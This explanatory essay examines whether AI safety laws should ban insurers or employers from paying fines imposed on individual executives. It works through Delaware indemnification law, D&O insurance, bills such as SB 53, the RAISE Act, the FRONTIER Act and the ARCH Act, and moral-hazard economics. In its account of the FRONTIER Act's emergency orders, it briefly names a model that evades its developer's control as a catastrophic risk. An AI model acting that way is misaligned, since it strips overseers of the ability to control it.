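# Bans on Insuring or Reimbursing Individual Penalties under AI Safety Law

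## What would such a ban forbid, and who pays a fine without one?

AI safety laws place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A developer may have to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to the state. The penalty for failing to do so usually falls on the company. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a developer that does not publish the required documents or does not follow its own safety framework, as Sarah Abrams explained on the insurance blog *The D&O Diary*.

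A law can also impose an individual penalty, which is a civil or criminal fine on a named person, such as an executive or a safety officer. A related order, disgorgement, makes the person hand over the profit from a violation. Lawmakers have to decide whether someone else may pay on that person's behalf. A cover ban forbids insurers, employers or both from paying an individual penalty or a disgorgement order.

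The argument for a ban rests on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. If a safety officer expects her employer or its insurer to pay her fine, the fine does less to deter her from signing a doubtful report.

### A $1 million fine

Suppose a regulator fines the safety chief of a frontier developer $1 million. She had signed a report to the state that falsely said the company had finished testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

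The case is invented, and it goes further than SB 53, whose $1 million penalty falls on the developer. A proposed New York bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would require a senior officer to certify a developer's safety filings. The bill's fines, up to $1 million a day for a first violation, would still fall on developers, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. But once a named officer certifies a report, a legislature could attach a personal fine to that certification without much redrafting.

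Without a cover ban, the safety chief may well pay none of the $1 million. Her employer can pay it for her (indemnification), and the employer's insurer may then reimburse the employer. If the employer has run out of money, the insurer may pay her directly.

### What the company may pay, and what it must

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, and section 145 of the Delaware General Corporation Law governs how far they can help a director, officer or employee in legal trouble. Most of the section permits this help rather than requiring it. Section 145(a) expressly allows the company to pay the person's fines, as well as judgments, settlements and expenses (including lawyers' fees), when an outsider such as a regulator brings the case.

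The power applies only if the person acted in good faith and in a way she reasonably believed to be in the company's best interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. A judgment, settlement or conviction does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith.

Whether the company can pay the safety chief's fine therefore depends largely on what she knew. If she knew the tests were unfinished, the company would have great difficulty justifying payment. If a subordinate told her they were finished and she failed to check, it probably can pay. This would remain true even under a fairly forgiving safety law. Legislators narrowed SB 53's prohibition on false statements to exempt those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. If a law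 fined individuals on the same terms, everyone it fined would have acted dishonestly or unreasonably. An honest but careless person could still meet the Delaware test, because section 145 requires a reasonable belief about the company's interests, not about the truth of the report.

Her own company would be the first to judge whether she had acted in good faith. For a serving director or officer, section 145(d) leaves that decision to the directors who are not parties to the case, a committee of those directors, independent lawyers giving a written opinion, or the stockholders.

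A similar dispute has gone to court. Marc Hermelin was chief executive of K-V Pharmaceutical, a drug company that had put oversized morphine tablets on the market. He pleaded guilty to two federal misdemeanours that prosecutors can prove without showing fault, and spent fifteen days in jail. The court also ordered him to pay $1.9 million in fines and forfeitures, which he asked his former employer to cover. In *Marc S. Hermelin v. K-V Pharmaceutical Company*, the Delaware judge, Glasscock (2012), held that the statute did not oblige K-V to pay. But K-V's bylaws and a contract with Hermelin required the company to make the payments that section 145(a) only permits. He was therefore entitled to the $1.9 million, even though it was a punishment, unless K-V could show that he had not acted in good faith. Glasscock needed more evidence to decide that.

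Contracts like Hermelin's are common. As Glasscock observed, companies routinely settle these questions in advance by charter, bylaw or contract, and where the statute leaves them a choice, the contract controls. A safety chief with such a contract would not have to rely on the board's goodwill after a scandal. Section 145(f) also stops a company from amending its charter or bylaws to remove a right after the conduct in question has taken place, unless the provision granting the right already allowed that.

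The good-faith condition is also weaker in practice, at least when a case settles. Glasscock quoted an earlier Delaware ruling which found that courts had seldom applied the test to settlements, because the accused person usually works with the company, its lawyers and its insurers to resolve the case. If they all want the settlement, probably no one would go to court to argue that the safety chief acted in bad faith.

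Mandatory indemnification is narrower. Under section 145(c), a company must pay the legal expenses of a director or officer who has been "successful on the merits or otherwise". Delaware courts look only at the result, so an officer who escapes on a technicality has succeeded, and one who gets some charges dropped in a plea bargain has succeeded on those charges. Hermelin argued that his plea had spared him worse charges and so counted as a success. Glasscock disagreed because Hermelin had pleaded guilty to everything the prosecutors had actually charged. Mandatory indemnification therefore covers the legal expenses of a person who has defeated the claim, but never the $1 million itself.

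The safety chief may not even have that right. For conduct after 2020, section 145(c) limits it to directors and certain officers. The list of officers comes from the Delaware Code's *Process; Commencement of Actions*, where the legislature originally used it to settle whom a plaintiff can sue in Delaware's courts. It includes the president, the controller, the treasurer, and the chief executive, operating, financial, legal and accounting officers. Other officers qualify if the company's securities filings name them among its most highly paid executives, or if they have agreed in writing to count as officers for this purpose.

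In August 2026 another judge of the same court ruled in *Altigen Communications, Inc. v. Ryan Day* (Laster, 2026) that a chief strategy officer fell outside the list. Laster added that the list does not automatically cover chief risk officers or chief compliance officers either. The test is whether the person's duties match, or substantially overlap with, those of a listed role. The ruling concerned jurisdiction, but section 145(c) uses the same list for legal costs, so a safety chief could win her case outright and still have no statutory right to have her costs paid. The company may choose to pay them anyway, but because it doesn't have to, she has one more reason to get a written promise before she takes the job.

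Section 145(e) also allows advancement, in which a company pays a person's defence costs as they arise, before the case is decided. A serving officer or director must promise to repay the money if she turns out not to be entitled to indemnification; for other employees, the company can set its own terms. Repayment is generally due only after a court has made a final ruling against the person on that point, according to Financier Worldwide's *Director & officer indemnification and advancement provisions under Delaware law* (2021). Advancement covers only expenses, so it would pay for the safety chief's lawyers through a contested case, which can take years, but not for the fine.

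### Where the insurer comes in

Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance to cover claims against their leaders and often against the company itself. A policy typically has three parts. Side A pays individuals directly when the company is unable or not permitted to indemnify them. Side B reimburses the company for indemnifying them. Side C covers the company's own liability (in listed companies, mainly for securities claims), so it would not pay any of the safety chief's fine.

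Indemnification usually comes first. Irvin, Tucker and colleagues add in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* that D&O policies often require the company to indemnify its directors as far as the law permits when shareholders sue them on the company's behalf. Individuals turn to the insurer when the company won't pay, or can't because it is in financial distress. In the safety chief's case, an ordinary sequence would be for the company to pay the $1 million and then claim it back under Side B, minus the policy's deductible. Side A would matter if the developer had gone bankrupt, which is plausible after a serious AI accident.

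Side A also matters when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, which the law treats differently from a suit by a regulator. If the safety chief were sued this way over the same report, section 145(b) would let the company pay her expenses but not the damages, since the company would otherwise be paying damages to itself. Insurance can cover those damages, because section 145(g) lets a company insure its people against any liability they incur in their roles, "whether or not" it would have the power to indemnify them for it.

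Insurance is a less certain way to get an individual's fine paid than payment by the company. Many policies exclude some or all fines, and courts in some places refuse to enforce cover for them.

### What a ban can forbid

A lawmaker who wants the safety chief to pay her own fine can forbid insurers to cover it or forbid her employer to reimburse it. A broader rule would also forbid indirect payment, such as a $1 million bonus the following spring, a forgiven loan or a cheque from a friendly investor. Some bans will combine these rules, which is necessary because a ban on only one payer lets another pay the fine.

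A ban on insurance alone would stop Side A and Side B coverage from paying the $1 million. The company could still pay it from its own funds under Section 145(a), but could not recover the money from an insurer. This would matter little to a frontier developer. The RAISE Act 2.0 would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, as PYMNTS reported, and $1 million is a thousandth of that threshold. The ban would affect the safety chief only if her employer could not pay, refused to, or concluded that she had acted in bad faith.

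A ban on employer reimbursement alone would still let insurance cover the fine. One of the conditions on which Side A pays is that the company may not indemnify the safety chief, and the ban would meet it. Section 145(g) would let the company keep buying that policy, so it would pay annual premiums instead of occasional fines. The Delaware Code also allows companies to insure their people through a captive, an insurer typically owned by the business it insures. The captive's policy must exclude illegitimate personal profit, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of law, but mostly only after a final ruling in the underlying case has established them. Those exclusions would not apply to a safety chief who was merely careless.

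The drafter also has to decide whom the ban binds. If it binds only companies, the safety chief could still buy her own policy, and her employer could raise her salary to cover the premium. If it binds insurers, it would stop the sale, at least by insurers within the lawmaker's jurisdiction. If it binds the fined person, she could not lawfully accept the money from anyone.

### Which payments a ban can reach

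The $1 million is unlikely to be the only sum at stake. Suppose the safety chief also earned a $200,000 bonus when the model came out on time, her lawyers cost $600,000, and people harmed by the model sue her for $30 million. A ban could apply to some or all of these sums.

The fine is the obvious target of a ban, since it is meant to punish the employee and warn others. But if a court also orders her to give up a bonus and her employer replaces it, she keeps the profit from her violation, which is a problem in addition to the weaker deterrence.

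A ban that extended to victims' compensation would mostly take money from the people a safety chief had injured, because hardly any safety chief has $30 million. A lawmaker could sensibly forbid cover for the fine but allow, or even require, cover for the damages.

The hardest question is whether a ban should cover defence costs. The safety chief's legal bills begin before anyone knows whether she did anything wrong, and if she must pay them herself, she may settle a weak case because she cannot afford to fight it. Delaware's rules exist partly to prevent this. Glasscock described their aims as encouraging officials to resist unmeritorious claims and helping companies attract good officials. But the $600,000 in defence costs is more than half the fine, so a ban that excludes them would leave the employer paying a good part of what the violation cost her. A compromise modelled on advancement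 would have the company pay her lawyers during the case and require her to repay the money if the regulator won. That would be harsher than section 145, under which an officer who loses but acted in good faith may never have to repay anything.

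## Do any AI laws or bills contain such a ban?

No AI safety law or bill appears to ban insuring or reimbursing individual penalties. Most fine only companies, so such a ban would have little effect. A few proposals would let the government fine individuals too, but they have no rules on who may pay those fines. The ordinary rules would then apply, so a Delaware company could pay the fine of an employee who had acted in good faith.

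The table below compares seven texts. Two are American state laws: SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The third is Article 99 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets the Act's main fines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan draft, and its penalty figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The last two are model bills, which advocacy groups write hoping legislators will adopt them: the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, of July 2026.

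| Text | Who would pay the penalty | Highest penalty | Ban on paying an individual's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | $1 million | None known |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None |
| AI Act, Article 99 (EU) | Businesses that supply or use AI, and individuals who do so in their own name | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None known |
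| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | The developer | $1 million per violation | None known |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The developer; for emergency orders, individuals too | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | None |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (model bill) | Companies and individuals | 25 years in prison | None known |
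| ARCH Act (model bill) | The developer, possibly including its managers | $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure | None for employers; unclear for insurers |

### Laws that fine only companies

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and its duties, which are mostly to publish and report, fall on the developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, told NBC News that it was "more focused on transparency" than SB 1047, an earlier bill that concentrated on liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, according to the California Assembly analysis.

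Suppose the safety chief in the earlier example had signed her false report under SB 53. California could fine her employer but not her, so adding a ban on insuring or reimbursing individual penalties would have no effect in her case.

The RAISE Act has a similar design. New York's Attorney General can seek fines when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definition of a developer includes individuals, but a person would owe these fines only if they trained a frontier model and met that revenue threshold. Smaller developers have some of the same duties, but the section on fines does not apply to them.

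One provision is less clearly limited to companies. Large developers must give a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and three contacts. The office can fine "any person" that operates a large frontier model without a current statement or submits false information in one, and the Act's definition of "person" includes individuals. But the fine is $1,000 for each day that "the entity" fails to file or correct the statement. The developer also has the duty to file, so a court would probably conclude that the company owes the fine. Even if an employee owed it, the fine would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

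The three contacts are responsible for receiving the regulator's inquiries, but the Act sets no fine for them personally. A ban on insuring or reimbursing individual penalties would have no more effect under the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, because the developer would be fined even for a senior officer's false certification.

Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as measures that rely on developers publishing safety frameworks. The Great American AI Act would add licensed outside auditors to look for critical safety incidents. According to the Washington Examiner, a developer would owe $1 million for any violation, including failing to report a hazard the auditors found.

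Europe's fines are much larger. The €35 million maximum in Article 99 applies to uses of AI that the EU prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An individual who sells an AI system in her own name could owe an Article 99 fine, but neither article sets a fine for the executives of a company that breaks the rules.

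### Proposals that could fine individuals

Most fines in the FRONTIER Act would also fall only on developers, which the bill defines as entities. A developer that knowingly put a false statement in its public report on a new model would owe up to $1 million a day. The safety chief who wrote the statement would owe nothing under the bill, though prosecutors could still charge the chief under general laws, such as the one against lying to a federal agency.

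The bill treats emergency orders differently. These would let the Secretary of Commerce make a developer stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model could qualify if it helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

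The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them in the activity it restricts. A person or company that violated it would face the same maximum penalty of $10 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days, so a person who ignored one throughout could in theory owe $450 million.

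The safety chief could be liable for an honest mistake. Suppose the Secretary orders her employer to stop using a model internally. Such an emergency order also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. The engineers then train a smaller model, partly on text that the suspended model had already produced. The company's lawyers tell the safety chief that the order doesn't cover the smaller model, and she lets staff use it for three days. If a court disagrees with the lawyers, she could owe up to $30 million.

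Her employer could probably pay the penalty for her, because she had relied on legal advice and so would have a strong claim to have acted in good faith. Nothing in the FRONTIER Act would prevent this. Hers is probably the clearest case in any current AI bill where a ban on insuring or reimbursing penalties would make a difference.

The ban would matter much less for deliberate violations. A person who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed someone else to do so, could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both. Because the offence includes directing a violation, prosecutors could charge an executive who told the engineers to carry on, even if she never touched the model. Delaware's extra condition for criminal cases already makes it hard for a company to pay that executive's fine, since someone who wilfully broke an order she had read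 could hardly claim she had no reason to think her conduct was unlawful. Her employer could more easily cover the civil penalty, which is up to ten times larger.

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed auditing organisation. The organisation's lead assessor would sign a certification that each report was accurate and left out nothing material. The bill prohibits the organisation from knowingly misrepresenting the facts, but the civil penalties in that section apply only to developers. The organisation could lose its licence, but the assessor would owe no fine. If Congress later added a fine for assessors, it would have to decide who may pay it, as with the safety chief.

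The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. This would probably make much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable, so a state would gain little by adding a personal fine, and a ban on insuring or reimbursing it, to the duties in those laws. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so a rule that bars insurers from paying any individual's regulatory fine, in any industry, would be more likely to survive than one written for AI companies.

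The ARCH Act could reach individuals by another route. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove anyone was careless. Catastrophic harm includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Victims could sue for compensation, and the state's Attorney General could seek civil penalties.

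The definition of a developer includes any person who controls the company by managing the day-to-day building, testing or release of its models. It exempts passive investors and individual board members who do not exercise that authority, which suggests that a board member who does exercise it could be personally liable. A chief executive who decides which models to train and when to release them seems to fit the definition. A safety chief who runs the evaluations may or may not fit it, because a court would have to decide whether that amounts to controlling the company.

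A manager who met the definition could owe a penalty even if she had taken every reasonable precaution. In that case she would easily pass Delaware's good-faith test, and her employer could pay the penalty for her. She could also owe compensation to victims, because each developer in the chain that produced the model would be liable for the whole amount. After a disaster on this scale, victims would need the company's money or an insurer's.

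### Proposals that rely on prison

No employer or insurer can serve a prison sentence for someone else. Marc Hermelin had to pay $1.9 million and spend fifteen days in jail, and he could ask K-V Pharmaceutical to reimburse only the money. A ban on insurance and reimbursement therefore matters less in a law that threatens executives with prison than in one that only fines them. The company can usually still pay for the executives' lawyers.

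The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill relies heavily on prison sentences. It would require permits to train, store or release the AI systems it classes as most worrying, and to own the hardware for them. *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi's section-by-section review of the bill, lists felonies with sentences of 10 to 25 years for people who ignored an emergency order, trained a model after the government had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or knowingly lied in an application. If the safety chief had known that the tests were unfinished and had put the false claim in a permit application, she could have gone to prison for at least ten years.

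As Zvi pointed out, many of these crimes require the government to prove what the person knew or intended. Careless people would mostly face the bill's misdemeanours, which carry six months to a year in prison plus fines. One covers recklessness about the bill's requirements that leads to a failure, and another covers using or improving a frontier model without a permit. Zvi disliked the incentive this created, because a developer that went ahead after being refused a permit would commit a felony, while one that never applied would commit a misdemeanour.

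Prison is therefore a poor substitute for a ban on insuring or reimbursing fines in the cases where such a ban matters most. Prosecutors can threaten a long prison sentence against a safety chief who lied, but one who only failed to check is more likely to be fined, and a Delaware company can often pay a fine for carelessness on her behalf.

The same bill would let the regulator require permit applicants to buy insurance, and would give weight to their plans for obtaining it. The bill would make developers strictly liable for harm, and insurance would help them compensate victims. If a legislature added a ban on insuring penalties to such a bill, it would have to say that the ban applied only to individual fines, not to this compulsory insurance. Otherwise the regulator might require a policy that the ban made illegal.

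It is less certain whether either of the Center's model bills has such a clause. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists civil and criminal liability among the main provisions but does not mention insuring or reimbursing individuals. A successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and would require independent audits before a model's release. The announcement from the Center for AI Policy (2025) mentions a standard of care and clearer liability for damage, but not who may pay an individual's fine. A short announcement could easily omit such a clause, so its absence is only weak evidence that the bills lack one.

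### Clauses that protect customers

Some AI bills include a clause that would stop a developer from making its customers pay for the developer's liability. This clause is easy to confuse with a cover ban because it also restricts indemnification.

Suppose an electricity company uses a frontier model to help run its grid. To get access, it signs a contract promising to repay the developer for any lawsuit over the model. The model then causes a blackout that kills more than 100 people, and a court orders the developer to pay $2 billion. Under the contract, the developer could make the electricity company cover that amount, though the company had little ability to test the model or make it safer.

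The ARCH Act would prevent this. Customers would have no liability under the Act as long as they were independent of the developer. Section 7(c) would also void any contract term that makes someone who is not a frontier developer cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act or pay for the developer's legal defense, whether the parties signed the contract before or after the harm. The Act's findings assert that developers routinely use contracts with other businesses to pass on liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, also presents the clause as protection for these downstream businesses.

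A developer that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to make its models safe. A similar argument supports a cover ban, because an officer whose employer pays her fines has less reason to check a report. But section 7(c) concerns customers' payments to a developer, not a company's or insurer's payments for an individual.

Section 7(c) would therefore not stop the safety chief's employer from paying her fine. If she didn't count as a frontier developer, the clause would not apply to a promise to indemnify her. If she did, her employer would be one too, and the clause only voids promises made by parties that are not frontier developers.

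The clause is also weaker than a prohibition because it only makes a promise unenforceable. The electricity company could refuse to pay the $2 billion, and the developer could not sue for it in that state's courts. But section 7(c) would not stop the electricity company from paying if it wanted to, perhaps to keep its access to the model. A law that only voided indemnification contracts for executives would have the same weakness. The safety chief could no longer demand her $1 million, but a friendly board could still give it to her.

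Older bills contained similar clauses. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to people in return for access to its products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, had a comparable clause.

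The amended RAISE Act has no such clause. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company may be responsible for a harm. One possible reason for the change is that the Act's fines punish failures to report and to publish and follow a safety framework. These are mostly the developer's own failures, so a customer would have little reason to agree to pay for them. The Act also gives victims no new right to sue, so it creates no large compensation bills for a developer to pass on.

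Contracts can still shift some of the burden of a transparency law. Abrams expected that SB 53 might lead companies to pass obligations down to their business partners by contract and examine their suppliers more closely. A supplier might have to provide test results or promise that its work was safe. This could cost the supplier money, but it would not affect what any individual at the developer paid.

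A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), treats customers differently. It would apply product liability law, which makes manufacturers answer for defective goods, to frontier models. Companies that distribute or use a model could be liable alongside its developer, with each one's share depending on how much it contributed to the harm. According to the institute's summary (2026), the bill would void agreements that shift the developer's share of liability to others. In the blackout example, the electricity company might have to pay for its own mistakes but not for the developer's.

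An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. If the developer in the blackout example qualified, it would owe no damages for the deaths and so would have none to pass on. The bill would not settle who pays a fine imposed on an individual.

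Read literally, section 7(c) of the ARCH Act might void a developer's own liability insurance for catastrophic harm. An insurer is "a person other than a frontier AI developer", and a liability policy is a contract in which the insurer promises to indemnify the developer and often to defend it in court. The section might also void a D&O policy that covered a manager who counted as a developer.

That would amount to a badly designed cover ban. It would bind insurers but leave employers free to pay, and it would apply to victims' compensation as well as fines. If a disaster bankrupted the developer, victims could lose the insurance money that might have compensated them. A court would probably reject this reading, since the findings and the summary discuss contracts with downstream businesses rather than insurance policies. But an insurer facing a $2 billion claim would have a strong incentive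 to argue for it. A legislature that adopted the model bill could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that exempts insurance policies.

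## Why would payment by someone else weaken a fine?

The strength of the moral-hazard argument depends on how much of the fine the employer or insurer pays and whether they have another way to make the person careful.

### The basic calculation

Suppose the safety chief is deciding how thoroughly to check a report before she signs it. Call her level of care e and its cost to her c(e). The cost includes her time, arguments with colleagues who want to release the model, and any bonus she loses through delay. More care makes a fine less likely, so the chance of a fine, p(e), falls as e rises. The fine is F, and someone else pays a share s of it. On average, she can expect to lose:

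c(e) + p(e)(1 − s)F

She will add care as long as a little more of it saves her more in expected fines than it costs. She stops where:

−p′(e)(1 − s)F = c′(e)

The left-hand side is what slightly more care saves her, which is the drop in the chance of a fine multiplied by the part of the fine she would pay herself. The right-hand side is the cost of that extra care. As s rises, the saving shrinks and she takes less care. If s is 1, care saves her nothing, so she takes only the care that costs her nothing.

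For example, suppose that rerunning some tests would cost her $50,000 in effort and delay, and would cut the chance of a $1 million fine from 10% to 4%. If she pays the fine herself, rerunning the tests cuts her expected fines from $100,000 to $40,000. That saves her $60,000, so she reruns them. If an insurer would pay 80% of the fine, rerunning the tests saves her only $12,000, so she skips them.

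Much less cover would have the same effect. She breaks even when someone else pays a sixth of the fine, or about $167,000, so the tests are worth her while only if she would have to pay more than about $833,000 herself.

Some of that can be harm to her career rather than money. If a regulator publicly found against the safety chief, she might lose her job and struggle to get another like it. If avoiding that is worth more than $833,000 to her, she will rerun the tests even if someone else would pay the whole fine. Cover therefore matters most for people whose careers would survive a fine, such as someone about to retire or someone whose colleagues think the rule is silly.

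### When the insurer can see how careful she is

An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful people less. With 80% cover, it would pay $80,000 on average if the safety chief skips the tests and $32,000 if she reruns them. If the insurer can see which she does and prices the policy accordingly, rerunning them cuts her premium by $48,000. She also saves $12,000 on average on the part of the fine she would pay herself. Her total saving is $60,000, the same as without insurance.

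*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) analysed how insurance affects care when insurers have information about their customers' behaviour and when they do not. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, also by Shavell, pointed out that an insurer doesn't have to watch customers in advance, because it can examine their behaviour after a claim and refuse to pay those who took less care than the policy required. Delaware's good-faith condition works a little like this, but it is weaker, because an honest person who failed to check can still meet it.

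The moral-hazard argument therefore depends on there being some care that the payer cannot observe or price. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmstrom (1979) studied contracts in which one party pays another whose effort it cannot see directly. Even imperfect information about effort can improve such a contract if it reveals something that the results alone do not. For instance, an insurer might ask for test logs and charge more if half the tests are missing. Checking whether the safety chief had read the logs properly or asked her staff awkward questions would be much harder.

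An insurer that cannot see any of this can still leave part of the loss with the customer. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. With full cover, the customer has no reason to take it, and a fair premium is $10,000. With $60,000 of cover, he would have to pay the other $40,000, so the precaution reduces his expected loss by $1,200 and he takes it. The fair premium is then only $4,200. Many customers would prefer this policy to full cover, but some fear a large loss so much that they would rather buy more cover and take less care.

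An insurer that could not see the safety chief's effort would have to limit her cover to about $167,000. Insurers don't always do this. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, noted that doctors typically had almost complete cover, although standard theory predicted that they would have to pay part of each claim. Danzon's explanation was that courts make mistakes about negligence, so doctors want insurers to defend them, and an insurer has less reason to fight a claim when the doctor pays part of it. A safety chief might want full cover for the same reason.

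Shavell did not think insurance should be banned just because it can make people less careful. If injurers have to pay for all the harm they do, and can afford to, they pay for their carelessness through higher premiums, and victims receive full compensation with or without insurance. In that case, a ban would only take away protection that injurers were willing to pay for.

The argument fails when people escape liability or cannot afford to pay. Such people already take too little care, and insurance can make this worse if the insurer cannot see what they do. Shavell suspected that a ban would often be justified for crimes, partly because insurers can rarely observe the relevant behaviour in advance. Both conditions could easily hold for personal fines under an AI safety law. A false report may never be discovered, and the harm it conceals could be thousands of times larger than its author's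 savings. Whether D&O insurers can monitor executives well enough to make up for this is an empirical question.

### When the employer pays

The employer usually pays for the D&O policy, so it would keep the $48,000 that the insurer took off the premium when the safety chief reran the tests. She would gain only if the employer rewarded her.

The same problem arises when the company pays the fine from its own funds. If it pays the whole fine, the safety chief saves nothing by rerunning the tests, but the company saves $60,000 in expected fines, so it has a good reason to make her rerun them. Reimbursement does not make her less careful if the company can see whether she has rerun them, because it can then make the tests a condition of her job, or pay her slightly more than $50,000 for the trouble, and still save money. An employer can often do this more easily than an insurer, because it sets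 her tasks and keeps the records.

If the company can't see her effort, it has to penalise her for the result. To make the tests worth her while, it would have to take about $833,000 from her after a fine, perhaps by cancelling a bonus or unvested shares. But a company that paid $1 million for her and then took back $833,000 would have undone most of the reimbursement. The worry is that companies will pay the fine and not take the money back, either because they can't impose such a loss or because they don't want to.

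Raising the safety chief's salary doesn't weaken the fine the way reimbursing her does. If she has to pay her own fines, she will want about $40,000 in extra pay to cover the 4% risk that remains even if she reruns the tests. She keeps that money whether or not the regulator fines her, so rerunning the tests still saves her $60,000 on average. Reimbursement removes that incentive because she gets it only if she is fined.

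### Why penalise a person when the company is already liable?

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that a state often has little reason to punish employees if their company must already pay for any harm they cause. A company that faces the full cost of an accident will use pay and dismissal to make its staff careful, so a personal fine would duplicate the company's own discipline.

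Personal fines become useful when a company cannot penalize its employees heavily enough itself. A dismissed employee may quickly find another job. The company can sue her, but it can recover only what she owns, and it has to find the money first. A state can threaten her with jail if she doesn't pay a fine, so she may empty her accounts and borrow from relatives to pay it.

Polinsky and Shavell illustrated this with an accident that would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut its probability from 4% to 1% by taking care that costs him $2,000. This is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. But the most the company can do to punish him is withhold his wages of about $32,000, so care saves him only about $970 in expected lost pay, and he doesn't take it. If the state can also fine him $100,000, care saves him an expected $4,000 or so, and he takes it.

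The company benefits as well. It pays higher wages because the job now carries a risk of fines, but accidents become rarer, and its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also reduce the company's liability by the amount of the fine, so that the fine and the remaining liability together equal the harm. This would lower the company's cost to $37,000. If liability were reduced this way, they would let employees buy insurance or accept reimbursement, because the company and the employee would then bear the cost of any drop in care themselves.

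In this example the company would not want to reimburse the fine, because it profits when the fine makes its employee careful, so a ban would be unnecessary. But as the first section described, many companies promise in advance to indemnify their leaders as far as the law allows. Those companies must have some other motive. Some want to protect honest employees from mistaken penalties, and others may want their employees to break the law.

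The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman discussed several of these issues in the 1984 article *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls*. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) reports that Kraakman and another legal scholar, Christopher Stone, saw a reason to punish individuals when a company has too few assets to pay a sufficient penalty. They also suggested that banning reimbursement would make it more expensive for a company to break the law, because employees who bore the risk themselves would demand more money to go along with it.

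Suppose skipping the tests would let the developer release its model a month early and earn an extra $2 million. If the developer can reimburse the safety chief for fines, it doesn't have to offer her anything more, since skipping the tests already saves her $50,000. If it can't, skipping them costs her $60,000 in expected fines, $10,000 more than she saves, so the developer would have to pay her a little over $10,000 to do it. That is trivial next to $2 million, but the payment would be specifically for breaking the law. It would look much worse in court than a standard indemnification clause, and an honest safety chief might report the offer.

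An Australian case shows how reimbursement can support deliberate violations. Joseph Myles, a construction union official, organised a blockade of a building site because the contractors would not accept one of the union's delegates. According to the High Court of Australia's *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Construction, Forestry, Mining and Energy Union* (2018), the trial judge, Mortimer, fined the union A$60,000 and Myles A$18,000. It was his fifth set of violations. Mortimer inferred that the union was consciously pursuing a strategy of disruption regardless of the law or the penalties, and that both the union and Myles expected the union to pay his fines. If it did, their deterrent effect on him would be "diminished almost to the point of disappearance". She therefore ordered the union not to pay, and higher courts later considered whether the statute let her do so.

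### The argument for fining only the company

If an employer reimburses a personal fine, it in effect becomes a fine on the company. A legislature could accept this and set the company's own fine high enough to deter violations.

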